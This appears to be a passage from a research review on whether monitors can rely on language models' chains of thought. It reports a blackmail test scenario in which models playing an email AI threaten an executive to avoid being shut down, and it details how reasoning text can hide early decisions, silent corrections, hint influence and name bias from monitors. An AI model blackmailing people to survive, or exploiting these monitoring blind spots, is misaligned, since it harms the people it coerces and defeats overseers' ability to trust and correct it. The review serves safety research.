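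The claim that later sentences change nothing also depends on having seen the whole chain. If a late check overturns a confident answer, the forced answer changes at that check, and the boundary usually moves there. The checks that remain after the boundary are therefore mostly ones that confirmed the answer. Someone reading the chain as the model writes it can't know whether the next check will also confirm the answer. Wording doesn't help much, because Scalena and colleagues found that sentences opening with words like "wait" and "but" are about as common after the boundary as before it.

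The boundary's position varies a great deal between model families. Gemma 4 often reaches it after 13% to 23% of the chain, while gpt-oss-20b reaches it after 43% to 68%. If the bank's model behaved like Gemma 4, a reviewer could find most of what mattered in the first quarter of the notes, but would have to read about half or more if it behaved like gpt-oss-20b.

In many chains, the model is confident of a different answer for a while before it reaches its final one. These confident intermediate guesses were especially common on the logic puzzles. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains with such a guess averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for those without. Separate chains for the same problem also tended to pass through the same intermediate guesses. Chains with intermediate guesses have more than one turning point, and a reviewer who looked only at the last would miss how the model came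 to reject its earlier answers.

Locating the boundary by forcing answers requires a separate run for every sentence, so Scalena and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to detect when the model has settled on its final answer. On held-out MATH-500 chains, the probe for gpt-oss-20b fired at the boundary or soon after it 92% of the time, but exactly at the boundary only 27% of the time. The probe for Gemma 4 missed the boundary in a quarter of the chains. A monitor could use such a probe to detect that the model has probably just decided, which would narrow the search to a few sentences.

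### How much the jump proves

A sharp jump in probability can make the sentences look more unequal than they are. Suppose the bank's model writes three remarks that each multiply the odds of refusal by 49, and the odds start at 1 to 343. The odds become 1 to 7, then 7 to 1, then 343 to 1, so the probability of refusal rises from 0.3% to 12.5%, then 87.5%, then 99.7%. The middle remark adds 75 percentage points, about six times as much as either of the others, although all three are equally strong evidence. But this only happens when each remark is strong. Twenty slight remarks would produce a gradual climb, so the jumps on MATH-500 are evidence against diffuse influence in those chains.

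The choice of chains is a bigger limitation. Scalena and colleagues required a rise in confidence of at least 50 percentage points, which would exclude a chain that took the model from 60% to 95%. They also dropped every chain for a problem that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. This makes sense for a study of how reasoning produces answers, but it removes many of the chains in which no sentence matters much, so the average concentration across everything a model writes could be much lower.

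The tasks also make sharp jumps unusually likely. A mathematics problem has one checkable answer, and often a single calculation produces it. The model can't give the answer until it has done that calculation, and then it can read it off. A loan decision needs no such calculation. The model could refuse the loan at any point, so its forced answer could shift gradually from the first sentence to the last.

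### Answers that form before the text gives them

If the model has settled on an answer before it starts to write, its chain may have no decisive step. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. At many points in each chain, they predicted the model's final answer with a probe and by making the model answer immediately. They also asked a monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether the text so far had settled on one of the options. The monitor could decline to name one, which discouraged it from solving the question itself.

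On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, all the methods started near chance and improved at similar rates. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the monitor improved as the chain went on. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, so on the hard questions the text revealed the answer about as fast as the model formed it. For gpt-oss-120b the figures were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast between the two sets of questions.

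In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and never fell below 90%. In one of these chains, about a historical term, the model wrote that it needed to recall the meaning and then went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. A reviewer looking for a decisive sentence in that chain would probably pick one by mistake. In a chain about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for an older version. The model wrote at step 38 that the newer version works differently, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same point. A readable decisive step like this would help a monitor.

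Chains with more expressions of doubt are more likely to contain a real change of mind, but the doubts don't reliably show where it is. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realizations were about half as frequent in the chains where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045 in the others). But when Boppana and colleagues checked whether such sentences fall within ten steps of a shift in the probe, they found no consistent pattern. Similarly, Scalena and colleagues found that "wait" is as common after the boundary as before it.

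*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports a similar gap for nine models on seven benchmarks. On 61.9% of steps, its measure of whether the model had internally committed to an answer matched whether the text had reached that answer. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilized while the model was still writing. Agreement varied widely by task, from 91% for a Llama model on one logic benchmark to 4% for a Qwen model on a planning benchmark. A comparison of four models from different families found no significant difference between them.

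That seems to contradict Scalena and colleagues, who found that the model family matters more than the task. But the two studies measure different things, and the filter may explain part of the disagreement. It removes the problems that a model can solve without reasoning, which makes the remaining problems in each benchmark more alike and would hide much of the difference between easy and hard tasks.

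*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that models that commit to an answer early write chains with more reasoning flaws. These flaws might alert a careful monitor that the stated argument didn't produce the answer, but a monitor that took the argument at face value would be mistaken about what caused the answer.

The same thing happens with actions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied whether two small reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search function. Before the first word of reasoning, a probe could already predict whether the model would call a tool, with a score above 0.9 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probe might have been picking up on the prompt rather than a decision, since a tool call is unlikely when the request matches none of the available tools. So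 the researchers also pushed the model's internal activations toward or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the push.

The reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When asked to play the song "Baby Shark" with only a volume control available, one model normally explained that it couldn't. When researchers pushed it toward a tool call, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. A monitor could flag the obvious bad inference in the text, but the researchers had caused the decision from outside the text.

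### Variation between chains from the same model

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, give reason to doubt that a single rating of a model as concentrated or diffuse would be enough for a developer to choose a monitor. They studied sixteen open-weight models on four benchmarks, three in mathematics and one in science. They sampled complete continuations from points along each chain, which avoids the main weakness of forced answers, and measured how evenly the movement in the answers was spread across the steps. Their index is the effective number of steps divided by the number of steps measured, so a low value means that a few steps account for most of the movement.

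Just over half of the variance in this index was between chains that the same model wrote for the same benchmark. Differences between models accounted for about 36%, and differences between benchmarks for about 4%. Some of the variation within a model is probably sampling noise. The sixteen models range from base models to models trained with reinforcement learning, so the differences between them are probably larger than a developer would see when choosing among similar products. Still, which model wrote a chain only weakly predicts how concentrated the chain is.

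Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues also found that the most accurate combinations of model and benchmark had more concentrated movement, by about 0.9 standard deviations. Such a link would be convenient because developers already train for accuracy, but longer chains could account for some of it, since extra steps that don't affect the answer lower the index just as padding raises the Gini coefficient. The chains in the accurate group were also short for a reasoning model, averaging about 240 tokens, compared with about 4,200 in *Thought Anchors*.

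### Agents and larger models

The sharp jumps look less typical when a model has to act. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put gpt-oss-20b, which Scalena and colleagues also tested, in a small maze drawn in text. The model had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal, and it reasoned before each move. In 1,276 of these decisions, the researchers forced the model to choose a move at many points in its reasoning.

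The preferred move settled about halfway through the chain, much as in mathematics, but it got there less directly, switching 6.0 times on average. The probability of the eventual move averaged 0.35 over the first tenth of the chain and 0.92 over the last quarter. Averaging over chains could produce that smooth rise, but not the repeated switches. Some switches may be harmless, since two moves in a maze can be equally good. A reviewer would still find several points where the decision changed and no obvious reason to treat any one of them as decisive.

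The text also lagged behind the decision. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly stated its choice while reasoning, its forced choice had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The changes of preference usually didn't follow from a corrected fact either. Okcu and colleagues asked the model factual questions about its surroundings as it reasoned. Only 14 of 682 changes of preference came with a change in the accuracy of any answer, so a monitor that looked for a corrected fact behind each change would rarely find one.

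New text could still change the model's preference after it had settled on a move. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the second-choice move was correct, the preference switched in 62.5% of cases even where the model had been at least 95% confident. This is a heavy-handed intervention, but it suggests that a commitment boundary marks where the model stopped changing its preference in that chain, though different text could still have changed it later.

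In longer tasks, the decisive step may be an action instead of a sentence. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly on questions that required it to search for evidence. When the model's internal states at the fourth step were more alike across runs, the runs as a whole varied less. The correlation was moderate (−0.35) and doesn't show that the early steps caused the later ones, but it fits the idea that an agent's first few searches can narrow what it does later. A poor choice of search terms would look minor to a monitor that reads each step separately.

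None of these studies covers the leading closed models, because companies rarely let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning to force an answer or access its activations to train a probe. The largest model studied is DeepSeek-R1. Boppana and colleagues compared it with smaller models trained to imitate it and found that the final answer could be read from the activations earlier in the larger models. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. In DeepSeek-R1, it was accurate almost from the start. If this trend continues, more questions will be easy enough for a model to settle before it writes anything. AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra solves fairly hard mathematics problems without written working is consistent with this. Decisive steps would then appear in the text mostly on tasks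 near the limit of the model's ability.

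## Redundant reasoning and steps that the model writes again

Suppose the bank deletes the sentence about last year's default from its model's notes, and the model still refuses the loan. The sentence may not have mattered, or the notes may contain a second reason that is enough for a refusal. The model may also have written about the default again a few lines later. If the bank changed the sentence instead of deleting it, the model may have corrected the error. Or the model may not have used its notes at all. The sentence gets a low influence score in all these cases, though they mean different things for someone who relies on the notes.

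### Two reasons that are each enough

Take an application where the notes mention both the default and a forged payslip. The bank runs the model many times with each combination and gets these results:

| Reasons left in the notes | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|
| Default and forged payslip | 96% |
| Forged payslip only | 95% |
| Default only | 95% |
| Neither | 20% |

Deleting either reason alone lowers the chance of refusal by one percentage point, too little to detect with 100 samples, but deleting both lowers it by 76 points. The refusal is overdetermined, meaning it has more than one sufficient cause.

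Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, bound how much removing one step can disrupt redundant reasoning. If a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, each sufficient by itself, then any one step belongs to at most one route, so removing it disrupts at most $1/k$ of the routes.

They use the bound to argue that most leading models don't really use their written reasoning. They removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and measured necessity, the share of removals that changed the answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, necessity was 0.1% when the model judged whether film reviews were positive. They argue that redundancy could explain this only if the model had at least 1,000 separate routes to a yes-or-no answer, which is absurd.

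The argument doesn't work. If necessity is at most $1/k$, a necessity of 0.1% means only that $k$ is at most 1,000, which is true even if there are just two routes. The bound also limits how many routes break, and the answer can survive as long as one route is intact. With two sufficient routes, as in the bank's example, necessity could be zero. The bound is more useful when necessity is high. OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88% on the same film reviews, so the bound allows only one route.

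A more informative test in the same paper compares accuracy with and without the whole chain. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 got 2% right without a chain and 96% with one, but removing a single step changed only about 1% of its answers. On the film reviews, gpt-oss-120b gained six points from its chain and had a necessity of 0.3%. Both necessity scores are low, although only Kimi depended heavily on its chain. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the structure of Kimi's chain helps while the content of its steps is interchangeable. But overlapping steps would produce the same result. The model can do without any one earlier line if the last line states the answer, and it can redo the final sum if the last line is missing.

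Scores from deleting single steps also vary widely between studies. Basu and Chakraborty report a necessity of 91% to 93% on GSM8K for two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports deleting 698 steps, one at a time, from the full-size model's chains on the same benchmark, and no deletion changed the answer. The models and procedures differ, but the gap is so wide that it is hard to treat either number as a general property of R1's reasoning.

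### Ideas that come back

When Bogdan and colleagues measured counterfactual importance, they didn't stop the model from returning to the same idea later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measures that account for this.

Resilience is the number of times an idea survives an attempt to remove it. The tester cuts the chain just before the sentence, lets the model continue, and looks for the new sentence closest in meaning to the old one. If the two are similar enough, the tester cuts again just before the new sentence and repeats. Suppose the bank cuts its notes before the remark about the default. If the remark comes back four sentences later, comes back again after a second cut, and doesn't appear after a third, its resilience is 2.

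Counterfactual++ importance measures what happens when the idea is gone completely. It uses only continuations in which neither the replacement sentence nor any later one means much the same as the original:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A'_{S_i}\mid \forall j\ge i:\ T_j\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A_{S_i})\,\big].$$

Here $T_j$ is the sentence at position $j$ in the new continuation. The other symbols mean the same as in plain counterfactual importance, which checks only the sentence at position $i$.

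Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a blackmail scenario devised at Anthropic. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that Kyle, an executive, is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The researchers took 20 chains from each of four reasoning models, all ending in blackmail, and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. A language model sorted each outcome into one of six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. The researchers also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage or making a plan.

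Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", were the easiest type to remove in all four models, lasting about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than that of planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle a threat to expose the affair. Plain counterfactual importance was nearly the same for every type, and Macar and colleagues attribute this partly to the model writing the removed ideas again.

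Plans score higher partly because of how the score is calculated. A chain of thought that never mentions threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat, so excluding every continuation that returns to the plan also excludes many of those that end in blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more surprising, because a reader would probably take those sentences to express the motive for the blackmail.

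Self-preservation could still matter despite this result. The prompt tells Alex to consider what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals, and that instruction remains when every sentence about survival is removed from the chain. Those sentences could therefore be redundant, because the prompt may supply the same motive. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and note that the model's internal reasons may differ from what it writes.

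The effect may also be less negligible than it looks. When an outcome has a probability near 50%, a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about two to four percentage points, which is as large as the effect of each remark in the bank's diffuse notes. The measure removes one idea and its close paraphrases, so the effects of several distinct remarks about survival could still add up. Inserting extra self-preservation sentences barely changed the blackmail rate, which is some evidence against this, although the same researchers did reduce blackmail by inserting other kinds of sentence.

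A sentence can be a good warning sign for a monitor even if it has little influence on the model's decision. For example, "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" should worry any reviewer, even if deleting it would leave the decision unchanged.

### How much of a chain the model can do without

Deleting whole stretches of text gives a better idea of how much of a chain is redundant. Zhai and colleagues cut each chain at different points, forced the model to answer, and found the earliest cut that gave the right answer. They counted everything after that cut as redundant. They studied 1,880 correct chains from four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, with steps that are often longer than a sentence.

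On average, 61% to 93% of the steps came after the earliest sufficient cut, depending on the model and the benchmark. In six of the eight combinations, the typical chain needed only its first step. Even on the hardest MATH-500 problems, 46% to 85% of the steps were redundant by this measure. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to find where the function $\log x^2$ is defined. The first step was enough for the right answer, but the model wrote 85 more, in which it derived the result again and considered which kind of logarithm was meant. On a base-conversion problem, by contrast, the model needed all 45 of its steps.

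The measure doesn't test whether the model can answer without reasoning, because the earliest cut comes after the first step. If one step is enough, the model may have worked out the answer in that step or been able to answer from the question alone. The method also stops at the first correct forced answer, even if the model would have switched to a different answer a few steps later. When a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, read the same partial chains and gave the answer, the redundant share fell to between 31% and 60%. Some of the apparent redundancy therefore depends on what the model reading the chain can work out without the remaining steps.

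*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* deals with the missing baseline by keeping only problems that the model got wrong in at least four of five attempts without reasoning. The researchers cut each chain at the earliest point where it was sufficient, then removed any step that gave away the answer by itself, and finally as many other steps as they could. The remaining steps made up 18% to 31% of the shortened chain, so even chains that the model clearly needs contain a lot of redundancy.

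A reader may not be able to find the redundant steps. When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro read the chains and choose which steps to remove, it left 31% to 43% of them, while removing steps in random order left only 22% to 33%. The random method made more attempts, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but reading the chains gave Gemini no obvious advantage. Zhai and colleagues tried a simple rule that stopped DeepSeek-R1 once two consecutive steps ended on the same number. The rule cut the text by 68%, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because the model often repeats an intermediate number before it does the final calculation.

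### Why training doesn't remove the extra steps

Zhai and colleagues attribute the redundancy to rewards that depend on the answer but not on the length of the chain. In their mathematical model, a problem requires $K$ successful advances. At each step the language model can try to advance, write something that makes no progress, or stop and answer. Each attempt to advance succeeds with probability $p$. The reward is 1 if the language model has made at least $K$ advances when it stops, and 0 otherwise.

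If one advance is enough and each attempt succeeds half the time, five attempts give a 97% chance of success and ten give 99.9%. Another attempt always raises the chance a little, and the reward doesn't penalize it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that no strategy with a finite average length can be optimal under such a reward.

This conclusion is too strong. The proof compares any given strategy with one that keeps trying until it has made $K$ advances. A model that can follow this strategy must be able to tell when it has succeeded, so it could stop then. It would need only $K/p$ attempts on average and still earn the full reward every time. The theorem holds for a model that can't tell whether it has solved the problem.

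Part of the argument still holds. Real models are often uncertain of their answers, so checking again can raise the reward slightly, and a reward that ignores length doesn't penalize checks that add nothing. This helps explain why training leaves redundancy in place, but it is a weaker explanation of why some models write so much more than others. Zhai and colleagues recommend a length penalty, which would at least give the model an incentive to stop.

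### What the model does with a wrong step

Another way to test a step is to make it wrong and see whether the model follows it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of four models. On GSM8K, three of them, smaller DeepSeek-R1 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They openly corrected the error less than 6% of the time. In one case, the reasoning concluded that the answer was $20, but the model correctly answered $18.

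The fourth model, Qwen3-4B, corrected its reasoning openly much more often, in 43% of cases on GSM8K and 82% on MATH-500. A monitor can easily follow an open correction, but when the correction is silent, a monitor that reads only the reasoning would predict the wrong answer.

Phan and colleagues considered whether the R1 models were solving the problem again after they finished reasoning. The silent corrections persisted when the researchers hid the original question, although the chain may still have contained enough information to redo the calculation. Such corrections were far less common when the models made the mistakes themselves. The 8-billion-parameter model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its normal GSM8K chains and recovered in about one in nine of those. But these are mostly problems that are hard for the model, whereas the researchers also planted errors in problems it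 could easily solve. The results therefore don't show that it is better at detecting planted errors than its own.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, studied how the response to a wrong step depends on the difficulty of the task. They started with correct chains, changed one step, removed everything after it and let the model continue. They distinguish three outcomes. In a silent bypass, the model ignores the error and gets the right answer. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the error to a wrong answer. These are the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B, which produced 21,238 continuations:

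| Benchmark | Accuracy before the change | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The split between bypass and self-correction is unreliable. The AI judge counted anywhere from 4% to 89% of the non-propagating cases as bypass, depending on how the researchers worded its instructions. The wording didn't affect error propagation, because that mostly depends on whether the final answer is wrong.

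The tasks in the table differ in the kind of error as well as in difficulty, so Jia and Mu also changed numbers in the multistep arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench Hard, as they had on GSM8K. Error propagation was 64.5%, about 16 times the GSM8K rate. Across 29 MMLU subjects, which share a question format, it ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts. This is good evidence that Gemma relies more on its written steps when a task is hard for it.

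The exact figures may be unreliable for two reasons. First, a correct solution to a hard problem may be fragile, so any disturbance could lead to a wrong answer, regardless of the planted error's content. Wrong continuations did reuse more of the planted wording than continuations that bypassed the error, which suggests that the content mattered too. Second, human annotators checked a sample of supposed error propagation on BIG-Bench Hard and found that 40% of the cases were really bypasses that the automatic scoring had marked wrong. The numerical answers to the arithmetic problems are easier to score, so that comparison is probably more reliable.

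The pattern was clearer for Llama-3.1-8B than for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, whose error propagation was 5.1% on GSM8K, 2.7% on MMLU and 16.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. Reasoning training may teach models to check their steps, which would make single steps look less influential even on tasks where the model needs its chain of reasoning.

Jia and Mu argue that on easy tasks a monitor can learn nothing from the chain, and that on hard tasks the model follows an error before a monitor can intervene. The experiment doesn't fully support either claim. As they acknowledge, a model that ignores a planted error may still have written an accurate account of its reasoning before anyone inserted the error. And a developer can hold back an answer or action until the monitor has read the whole chain, so the monitor doesn't have to catch the error as the model writes it.

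Harder tasks don't always make a model rely more on its steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, used chains of lookups among made-up names, where the model has to find one name to look up the next. They replaced the model's activations at one stated name with activations from a run where that step gave a different name. They counted a step as load-bearing only if the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

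For Qwen3-4B, 76.9% of steps passed this test, and the rate barely changed between two and six lookups. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, it fell from 68.4% with two lookups to 29.7% with six. The smaller model may have relied less on its written steps as the problems got longer. It may also have made more mistakes in the lookups that remained after the change, all of which had to be correct to reach the predicted answer.

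Editing the text gave a higher figure of 88.2% for Qwen3-4B. The gap between the two methods was 20 points with two lookups and 7 points with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much a model uses its stated steps, particularly on easy problems. However, replacing the activations for the original fact in the prompt changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time. Their internal method therefore seems to miss some real effects, which may explain part of the gap. In Kang and colleagues' addition problems, edits had the opposite bias and made a step look less important than it was.

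### Telling redundancy from diffuse influence

When every step scores low, the steps may be redundant or their influence may be diffuse, and deleting several steps together can show which. For example, two sets of notes might each contain twenty remarks. In the redundant set, only the default and the forged payslip matter, with the effects given earlier. In the diffuse set, every remark adds two points.

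| Remarks deleted | Fall in refusals, redundant notes | Fall in refusals, diffuse notes |
|---|---|---|
| The default, or any one diffuse remark | 1 point | 2 points |
| The default and the payslip, or any two diffuse remarks | 76 points | 4 points |
| All twenty | 76 points | 40 points |

In practice, the bank doesn't know which remarks to delete together. A chain of 144 sentences has 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million groups of three. The bank could instead run many trials, deleting each remark with a probability of one half. Refusals would fall by about 20 points on average with both sets of notes. With the diffuse notes, most trials would be fairly close to that average. With the redundant notes, about a quarter of the trials would remove both reasons and lower refusals by 76 points, while the rest would change almost nothing. The spread of the results would therefore be more informative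 than the average, provided the model didn't react to the gaps in its notes.

In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) use a more systematic method. They remove the least important step, check whether the answer stays the same, and repeat until they can't remove any more. The remaining steps form an approximate minimal core, a small set that still produces the answer. Across six benchmarks, they removed 46% of steps on average and kept the original answer in 86% of cases.

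They also report that the three most important steps had 65% of the total importance. Their chains typically had about ten steps, so an even spread would give three steps about 30%. However, they calculated importance by deleting one step at a time, and redundant steps score close to zero on that test. Redundancy can therefore make a chain look concentrated around the wrong steps. In the bank's notes, for example, a late phone bill worth two points would rank above both the default and the forged payslip.

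A chain can also have several minimal cores, as Chowdhury and Manocha point out. If the bank first removes either the default or the forged payslip, the other becomes essential and stays in the core. Suppose the notes instead give the applicant's postcode and the forged payslip as the two sufficient reasons. The core might contain only the payslip, and a reviewer who read just the core would see a good reason to refuse the loan. The postcode made no difference to this applicant, but it could be enough to refuse another whose payslip is genuine.

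## Influence spread over many small steps

A postcode can change the bank's decisions without appearing in the model's notes. The notes might contain the same kinds of remark about every applicant, but with a little more about debts, or a little less self-doubt, for those with poor postcodes. Researchers have looked for this kind of influence with causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a cause's effect passes through the written reasoning.

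### How much of an effect passes through the text

Suppose again that refusals rise from 20% to 80% when an application shows a certain postcode. The postcode could change the model's notes, which then lead to a refusal, or it could affect the final decision directly. To separate these two routes, the bank can take notes the model wrote after seeing the postcode, attach them to an application without it, and ask the model for a decision. It can then do the reverse, attaching notes written without the postcode to an application that shows it.

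| Refusals | Notes written without the postcode | Notes written with the postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode hidden at the decision | 20% | 65% |
| Postcode visible at the decision | 30% | 80% |

The notes alone raise refusals by 45 points, which is the indirect effect. The postcode alone raises them by 10 points, which is the direct effect. The remaining 5 points appear only when both are present.

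Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, apply this to hints in multiple-choice questions. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with a hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains the model writes for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. Then

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb{E}\,[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)],\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb{E}\,[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)].$$

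When a hint said that a professor favoured an answer the model hadn't originally chosen, it affected the model's answer through the chain of thought even when the chain didn't mention the professor. This happened in all three small models and on all three datasets. Other hints varied in how they influenced the answer. A hint that gave the answer in the question's metadata acted mostly directly, while black squares marking the right answers in the examples acted mostly through the chain. The AI judge that looked for mentions of the hint had a precision of only 36% and a recall of 31%, so some of the chains classified as not mentioning the hint may have mentioned it.

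*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), which swaps internal states instead of text, reports cases where a plausible chain of thought had almost no influence on the answer. An indirect effect measures the influence of the whole chain, so a tester has to divide the chain into pieces to find where a hint acts.

### Transplanting a hinted chain

In *Thought Branches*, Macar and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model each general-knowledge question 100 times with a professor's hint toward a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the wrong answer's share by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut each chain after every sentence, placed the text before the cut under the same question without the hint, and had the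 model complete each opening 100 times.

The longer the transplanted part, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. At each point the model chooses which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack, and the hint slightly biases many of these choices. Across all their chains, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. A reviewer would have trouble noticing this because the evidence is an absence of written doubts.

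The gradual rise is weaker evidence than it looks. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, a re-analysis with two smaller models, found that some questions in the source data appear more than once with identical chains. On the 28 distinct questions it shares with the original, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the hinted answer 30% of the time with no transplanted text and 99% of the time with the whole chain. But any chain that ends in an answer will lead the model to that answer. Transplanting correct chains, written without a hint, into a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its rate of correct answers from 33% to 91%. Transplanting hinted chains raised its rate of hinted answers by a similar amount, from 30% to 93%.

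There is no comparison with chains that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If those climb just as gradually, the climb shows how this model answers such questions and is little evidence of how hints work. The result for "Wait" doesn't have this problem, since it compares hinted chains with unhinted ones.

Macar and colleagues also argue that the model reasons sincerely under a bias, rather than inventing reasons for an answer it has already accepted. Their evidence is that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time. This doesn't settle the question, because the model could ignore most hints and still invent reasons for the answers it adopts from the rest.

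The timing of the rise depends on the kind of hint. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the transplant with the same model on 40 medical chains that never mentioned the misleading sentence in their prompts. When that sentence was a made-up clinical claim, the wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the chain. When it merely asserted which option was right, the wrong answer did so only after 72% of the chain. The model can reason from a false fact, but a bare assertion may matter only when it has to choose an answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad also had no comparison chains, and they note that the late rise could be the point at which the model ordinarily commits to an answer.

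Chains that never mention the misleading information are also a minority. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's data, 2% to 19% of chains left the misleading sentence unmentioned. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which twelve open-weight models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, Young found no mention of the hint in either the reasoning or the answer. The share was 2.4% when the hint was a professor's endorsement and about 38% when it was a visual pattern. Young searched for keywords such as "source" and "pattern", which can appear for unrelated reasons, so the true share could well be higher.

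### The same résumé under different names

Macar and colleagues also found signs of spread-out influence in hiring. They asked Qwen3-8B whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé. They chose eight résumés on which the model's answers varied, had it write 500 chains for each résumé and name, and grouped the sentences by meaning. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified, for example, pushed the model toward rejection. Sentences that favoured an interview were somewhat more common when the name suggested a Black woman than when it suggested a White man, with a correlation of 0.25.

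On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the name's effect, though the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés. This figure comes from a regression, which can attribute an effect to a sentence that only announces a decision. Macar and colleagues observe that "Therefore, the answer is no" goes with a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own. The 77.5% is therefore better read as evidence that the chain reflects the bias than as a measure of how much of the bias the chain causes. A reviewer reading one of these chains would see an ordinary remark about experience and have no reason to suspect that the name mattered.

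### What it takes to detect a small step

Forty sentences that each raise the chance of refusal by one point have the same total effect as one sentence that raises it by 40, but they are far harder to find. If a tester estimates the rates $p_0$ and $p_1$ before and after a sentence from $n$ continuations each, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}.$$

Suppose both rates are near 40% and the tester wants a difference of $\delta$ to equal two standard errors. Then $n\approx 8\times0.4\times0.6/\delta^2=1.92/\delta^2$. Detecting a 40-point jump takes about 12 continuations on each side, and detecting a one-point step takes about 19,000. Estimating the rate at all 41 points around the forty sentences would therefore take nearly 800,000 continuations. Even then, the tester would miss each step about half the time, because the estimate of an effect of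 exactly two standard errors falls below the threshold as often as above it. Detecting four in five steps would take twice as many continuations. The total effect is much easier to detect, since comparing the first point with the last takes only about a dozen continuations at each.

A monitor usually has a harder task, because it reads one chain and can't rerun the model. Suppose the bank's model makes 41 independent judgements about an applicant, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and refuses the loan if most are unfavourable. A poor postcode raises the chance of each unfavourable judgement to 55%, but never appears in the model's notes. This raises the refusal rate from 50% to about 74%. Even a perfect monitor, given the exact size of every change in probability, would typically calculate that the notes were only 1.2 times as likely with the postcode's influence as without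 it.

Concentrating the influence wouldn't solve this. If the postcode influenced only one decisive judgement, making it unfavourable 74% of the time instead of 50%, the perfect monitor's ratio would be about 1.1, which is slightly worse. A fair-sounding judgement reads the same whether or not the postcode prompted it. Someone reading a single chain benefits from a decisive step only if the text reveals the reason behind it.

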